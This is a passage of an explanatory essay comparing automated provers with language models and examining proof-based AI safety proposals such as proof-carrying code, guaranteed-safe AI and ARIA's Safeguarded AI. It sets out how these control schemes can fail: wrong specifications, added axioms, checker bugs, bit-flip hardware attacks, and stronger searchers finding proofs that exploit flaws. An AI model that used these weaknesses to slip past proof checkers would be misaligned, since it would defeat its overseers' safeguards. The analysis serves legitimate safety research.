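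Language models are also trained on the research literature. Roman Sauer, who contributed to the collection of reactions by Proofs and Prompts, has a favourite technique that replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He found this technique, along with two recent papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Similarly, the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. A hammer can also combine known facts, but only those in a formal library, which rarely includes results from recent research papers.

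### How much is due to money and missing libraries

Specified search might do better if it had the same resources. The cost of the computation is the easiest part to compare. The table prices the earlier SAT searches at an assumed five cents per core-hour:

| Problem | Computation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keller's conjecture, dimension seven | 43 CPU hours | $2 |
| Empty hexagon | 2 CPU years | $900 |
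| Pythagorean triples | 35,000 CPU hours | $1,750 |
| Schur's problem, five colours | 14 CPU years | $6,100 |
| An August 2026 result, on average | tokens for a language model | $200 |
| An October 2026 result, on average | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | $100 to $1,000 |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | about 130 billion tokens | several million dollars |

Running costs cannot explain most of the gap, because a typical result from August or October cost no more than the hexagon search. The exception is Navier–Stokes, which cost far more than anyone has spent on a single search with a SAT solver or an automated prover. But spending that much on such a search would not have helped without a finite or first-order version of the problem to run.

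The table leaves out training, which is by far the larger expense for a language model. It also leaves out the years of mathematical work before each SAT search. Engineering effort is unequal too. Large companies build the language models, while one amateur wrote Drodi and university groups develop most of its rivals. This must explain some of the difference in results, though it is hard to say how much. More programmers would make Vampire faster and give it better strategies, but the evidence so far suggests that its inability to invent definitions is not due to a lack of speed.

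Missing formal statements are a more specific obstacle. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to use their AI agents on open problems, lists 57,410 of them, of which 1,939 have a statement in Lean. An automated prover cannot attempt the other 97% until someone formalizes them, while a language model can start from the English. Many of the problems also depend on definitions and theorems that no formal library contains.

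Learned systems are now reducing this handicap. GPT-6 Astra took less than a day to write a new piece of analysis in Lean, and every such proof can add definitions and lemmas that other programs can use. Hammers got much better on the Mizar library once they had tens of thousands of theorems to learn from and cite. If the same happens with research mathematics, specified search could take over more of the routine steps, and comparisons between provers would depend less on which ones can read English.

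## 2023 to 2026: what safety by proof requires of the reasoner

Anyone can check the Navier–Stokes proof by running Lean, even though nobody could follow the 10,000 agents that worked on it. Several proposals for making AI safe depend on being able to check a proof without following how it was found. They would let an AI system run a program or take an action only with a proof that the program or action meets a written requirement. The proposals differ in how much of the rest of the system people need to be able to read.

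### The proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base the plan in *Provably safe systems* on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1998. Each program comes with a proof that it satisfies a specification, a formal statement of what the program must and must not do. A secure chip checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. People decide on the specification with help from AI, and AI writes the program and the proof but may not write the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python. They expect the programs people finally run to be mostly ordinary code, because the inside of a language model looks too messy to verify.

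*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of approaches with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification would be a ranked set of rules. The car would also monitor whether the model's assumptions still hold, and switch to a simpler backup system if they don't.

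Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can read is near the bottom of the scale for world models. On the scale for verifiers, level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read. Level 9 is a sound proof of any length, which is enough if people understand the program that checks it, even if they can't interpret the AI itself.

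The largest attempt to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. The original plan included training specialized AI systems to write the models and proofs. ARIA (2025) explains that it dropped this part because it expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for that training to software tools for modelling and proof.

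Nora Ammann became director in 2026 and published a new plan that May. Her *Safeguarded AI* assigns search to AI, while "the checker stays small and trusted". People would concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

| Proposal | What can stay opaque | What people need to read |
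|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | the AI that discovers algorithms and writes code and proofs | the specification, the checker and usually the program that runs |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | the AI system and, if necessary, the proof | the checker and, ideally, the specification and world model |
| Ammann | the agents that search for proofs | the specifications, the assumptions and the checker |

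### Why the search can stay opaque

None of these proposals needs a transparent search, because they all rely on the same argument:

1. A formal proof is a finite list of lines, and each line either follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule or does not.
2. A short program can check every line without knowing how anyone found it.
3. If the rules are sound and the checker is correct, any list that passes the check proves its last line from the axioms.
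4. The last line therefore follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the list.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if language models "hallucinate nonsense", because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. Isabelle already checks proofs found by the provers behind Sledgehammer, and certificates allow the results of SAT solvers to be checked too. By this argument, a proof from Vampire deserves no more trust than one from a language model.

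The strength of the searcher still matters. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are safe, and may take only those with a proof of safety. These figures are invented:

| | Weaker searcher | Stronger searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions approved, out of 900 | 500 | 850 |
| Unsafe actions approved if the specification and checker are correct | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe actions approved if a flaw makes 20 of them provable | 5 | 18 |

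If everything else is correct, a better searcher only makes the system more useful. But a better searcher is also better at finding proofs that exploit a flaw, so specifications and checkers that were good enough for the provers of 2020 may not be good enough for those of 2026.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. If we also require the output to be as long as the input, a program can still satisfy it by returning 1, 2, 3 and so on. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input, each the same number of times.

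A correct statement can also leave out what matters. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also note that, for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". A proof that the missiles would launch only with the right code would have been valid, but it would have given little assurance because the code was so easy to guess.

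People often make mistakes in formal statements even when they have a clear original to translate, as they did in miniF2F and PutnamBench. A specification for safe driving would be much longer than a contest problem and would have no official version to check it against.

AI can help write specifications, but judging them is also difficult. ScienceToStartup, a website that summarizes research, describes a test in which Claude Code wrote specifications for programming problems. The researchers considered 98.8% of them arguably valid, but the benchmark's scoring method accepted only 81.3%.

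Sometimes a program can derive the specification from existing code. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating programs from Rocq to Lean, which reads the original program and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. This removes one source of human error, but the translation will reproduce any bug in the original, and the method doesn't apply to new programs because they have no original to match.

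A proof can also depend on an unjustified assumption. If a model may add the axiom "this program is safe", it can prove the program safe in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so a validator can reject unfamiliar ones, as MerLean-Prover's does. But safety proofs need some extra assumptions, because a world model consists of assumptions about the world. If one engineer writes that a car always stops within 50 metres and another writes that it needs 60 metres on ice, the world model contradicts itself, and a prover can derive anything from it, including that every action is safe.

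Engineers can use specified search to check a world model for contradictions before using the model in any safety proof. Vampire is suited to this because it normally works by deriving contradictions from clauses. If it finds one, the proof it prints shows which assumptions conflict. The model may still contain a contradiction if Vampire runs out of time without finding any.

### Proofs about the physical world

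A proof can show that a drone's software keeps it at least a metre from every wall if its position sensor is accurate to ten centimetres, but it can't show that the sensor is that accurate. Critics doubt that anyone can write down good enough assumptions for the dangers that matter most. *Provably safe systems* proposes, for example, that DNA synthesis machines should refuse to operate without a proof of safety. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, objects that such a proposal would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

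| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody understands biology well enough to model it. Even the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown, according to *Formal Verification is Overrated*. | A world model can include its own uncertainty, and simpler guarantees are possible now, such as synthesizers that cannot make certain listed pathogens (Dalrymple and colleagues). |
| The world may be too complex for any accurate model. | Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit (Dalrymple and colleagues). |
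| Verified software is welcome, but it can't replace other work on AI safety, and building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive (*Formal Verification is Overrated*). | Better verification can make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, while general AI develops (Ammann). |

The reply about DNA machines covers only a small part of the original claim. A proof can show that a program correctly compares a DNA sequence with a list of known pathogens, but it doesn't show whether a new sequence is harmless, because that depends on how the sequence affects the human body.

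Including the uncertainty keeps the guarantee from being overstated, but can make it very weak. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proved specification will hold for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.001, that minimum probability is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be a serious danger, an accurate world model must be possible. This is plausible, but the AI's own model could consist of billions of trained weights, in which case people could not audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues rate such a model at level 1, the lowest level on their scale for any world model.

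Ammann's programme has moved towards problems where these objections are weaker. Software is already a formal object, so a model of it can be exact, unlike a model of a cell. For scientific models, she suggests checking consistency rather than correctness.

### Mistakes in the checker

The trusted-kernel argument assumes that the checker works. The Lean kernel bug of July 2026 and AlphaGeometry's faulty step show that it may not. Independent checkers reduce this risk but don't remove it, as Kumar's double exploit showed.

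Automated provers have less protection than proof assistants, because each prints proofs in its own calculus and no common kernel checks them all. According to Sutcliffe, a program called GDV checks the structure of proofs in the 2026 competition: every formula must have a unique name, no argument may be circular, the starting formulas must come from the problem, and the proof must end with the conjecture or a contradiction. A proof could meet all of these requirements and still contain an invalid step.

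The organizers' tests with false statements partly make up for this, and after the competition they run the provers on the whole problem library. But both are evidence about the searcher, and a trusted checker is supposed to make such evidence unnecessary. In 2026 the organizers held the first ProoVer, a competition for programs that verify proofs, and began to measure how many earlier formulas each prover combines in one step. Steps that combine fewer formulas are easier for an independent program to check.

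A correct checker can also run on faulty hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the machines' physical behaviour. An attacker who can change one bit in memory may turn "reject" into "accept". *Provably safe systems* therefore calls for chips that detect tampering and erase their secret keys. The formal model of such a chip has to include every physical attack an attacker might try, which brings back the difficulty of modelling the world.

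### Proofs that nobody reads

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading all of it at one line per second would take five months without stopping, while Andrew Wiles's original proof is 129 pages long.

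Readers can trust the result without reading the 13 million lines, because the theorem fits on one line. Safety proofs rarely have such short conclusions. Stating formally that a program can't crash requires defining how the processor, the memory and the operating system behave, and a mistake in any definition can make the theorem meaningless. So the length of a proof matters less than the length of its final statement, including all the definitions it depends on.

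An unread proof can also hide how much depends on one assumption. Suppose a proof about a power station works only under the world model's assumption that two sensors never fail at the same time. An engineer who followed the argument would probably notice this, but the checker would accept the proof. Ammann's plan includes tools that look for such hidden assumptions and show them to people, so that reviewers don't have to search millions of lines for them.

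### Missing proofs and unproved decisions

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement true in all models of some axioms has a proof from those axioms, and on the fact that a computer has finitely many states. But a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it or write it down. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Checking every state would be a valid proof, but in practice the check would never finish.

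When a proof search fails, the property may be false, or the prover may just need more time. A system that blocks everything without a proof remains safe but also blocks many harmless actions. Learned provers can reduce these unnecessary blocks. On PutnamBench, accepting only proved statements would have allowed three statements with Sledgehammer in 2024 and all of them with Aleph in 2026.

Some decisions must be made before any prover could finish a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a self-driving car whose engineers verify a simpler backup system in advance, under weaker assumptions. The car switches to that system if it meets a situation outside its world model.

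Far more often, nobody asks for a proof. ARIA originally hoped to demonstrate a safer alternative to deploying powerful AI through general-purpose chat. One of its premises was that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it has since concluded that developments disproved this. Ammann now thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers. A chip that blocks unproved programs offers little protection if the same programs can run on someone else's chip, so Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard.

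A kernel also can't check what a searcher does while it looks for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it would have little knowledge of the outside world and no way to act on it. The strongest provers of 2026 are instead general language models, and the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could run code and search a stored copy of the internet. Vampire can only derive clauses, so specified search is easier to contain. This is a real safety advantage, though it doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid.

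### Verified software

Software provides the best evidence of what proof can do outside mathematics. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for every line of code. Ammann reports that in HACMS, a US military research programme, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

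In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how they turned existing tests into proofs. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, which means feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A proof covers every permitted input, including those a fuzz test never tries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

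EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply only to 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could replace the proofs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts their total length at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

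Comparing this with seL4's 20 person-years overstates the progress. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification says, while Claude's proofs show only that a program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't show that the output is correct, so an image library that turned every photograph black could pass. Still, even these limited guarantees used to require years of expert work, which made them impractical for most software.

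### Hammers against language models on program proofs

*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, January 2026) directly compares specified search with language models on software. Its benchmark contains 600 verification conditions, formulas that must be true for a program to be correct. Half come from C programs, including parts of Linux.

For example, a program that searches a sorted list of n items looks at the item halfway between positions lo and hi. One condition says that this item is inside the list:

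if 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi < n, then 0 ≤ (lo + hi)/2 < n

Another condition is that lo + hi is small enough for the computer to store. Many systems use whole numbers only up to 2,147,483,647, so this condition fails if lo and hi are both 1.5 billion. These two conditions are short, but the formulas in the benchmark average 583 basic terms.

| Prover | Proof assistant | Solved in one attempt | Solved in eight attempts |
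|---|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer | Isabelle | 18.00% | – |
| CoqHammer | Rocq | 5.67% | – |
| Minilang | Isabelle | 2.08% | 11.46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Isabelle | 1.34% | 6.25% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Lean | 1.67% | 3.00% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Lean | 0.50% | 2.17% |

Minilang, a language model that can call Sledgehammer, did worse than Sledgehammer alone. The two hammers together solved 27% of the conditions from C programs and 11% of those from textbook algorithms and competitions. Xu and colleagues suggest the difference arose because developers have optimized the underlying provers for industrial software.

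The choice of problems affected the scores. Xu and colleagues deliberately selected conditions so that a combination of five automated provers could solve 22% of them. The hammers use several of the same provers, so a score near 20% is unsurprising. They would probably have scored higher on a more typical selection. The combination solved about 62% of a set of ordinary examples, even after the researchers had removed the hints that programmers had written for it.

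A more serious disadvantage for the language models was that they had to write each proof without seeing the proof assistant's error messages. More than 24% of their Isabelle proofs contained syntax errors, such as missing brackets. A loop like the one Moalla and colleagues built would have returned these errors to the model for correction. The models also all date from 2025, and Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries suggest that newer agents would do much better. The hammers' lead is therefore good evidence that specified search suits this kind of problem, but weak evidence that it still outperforms language models.

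### Verifying a neural network

Safety by proof becomes harder when the system itself contains a neural network. Here is a tiny network with one input, x, between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2x)

y = h₂ − h₁

Suppose we want to prove that y is never negative. The quickest method works out the range of each number separately. h₁ is between 0 and 1 and h₂ is between 0 and 2, so y is between −1 and 2. This range includes negative values because the method ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x. A verifier can split the problem into cases instead. If x is at most one half, h₁ is zero and y is 2x, which isn't negative. If x is larger, y is 2x − (2x − 1), which is always 1.

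Every unit that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so 50 of them allow up to about 10¹⁵. Verifiers use better estimates to avoid most of these cases, much as a SAT solver avoids trying most colourings. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an undated web page, puts the limit of verification at about a million neurons in specialized cases. The properties verified are also modest, such as that a small change to an input won't change the network's answer. Properties of a large language model are even harder to specify, because nobody knows how to express "never helps anyone build a weapon" as a condition on a network's numbers.

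Ammann's programme is exploring certificates for systems with neural controllers. A simple case without a network shows the idea. A controller has to keep two errors, x and y, near zero. At each step, the new x is the old y, and the new y is half the old x. Starting from x = 1 and y = 3, x first jumps to 3, so it isn't obvious that the errors stay small. But consider this quantity:

V = x² + 2y²

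After one step, V becomes y² + 2(x/2)² = y² + x²/2, which is half its previous value. V starts at 19 and halves at every step, so x² never exceeds 19 and x stays between −4.4 and 4.4. Finding V takes some ingenuity, but one line of algebra is enough to check it.

For complicated systems, engineers can train a network to serve as the certificate V. The checker must then confirm that V decreases from every possible state, which requires reasoning about both V and the controller network. This works only if both networks are small enough to verify.

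### Replacing the network with a program

Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by replacing the trained network with ordinary code before deployment. An AI could write the program directly, or tools could extract it from the network. They suggest testing such tools on networks trained on simple tasks, such as sorting lists. The tool would have to recover the sorting method from the trained weights, and a prover could then show that the method works.

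They don't expect the replacement to perform worse. In their view, neural networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and this advantage ends once training has found a good method. Dalrymple and colleagues include the same idea as one option, but most of their approaches don't require it.

Theorem-proving results support this expectation only for narrow tasks. HAGeo kept up with a single AlphaGeometry2 search on IMO-30, and Vampire's plain strategies eventually solved nearly all the TPTP problems that its neural ones did. In both cases, people or simple tuning programs produced the readable version rather than extracting it from a network. SATLUTION's solvers provide some support for having an AI write the code directly.

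Readable programs have a discouraging record on broader tasks. If people could replace any trained network with equally capable readable code, they should be able to replace a language model that proves theorems. No readable program comes close to solving all of PutnamBench, let alone inventing the definitions and lemmas for a 199-page proof about the zeta function. A safety plan that needs a readable replacement for a general AI system would have to close this gap first, while a plan that needs only a readable checker can use the language model as it is.
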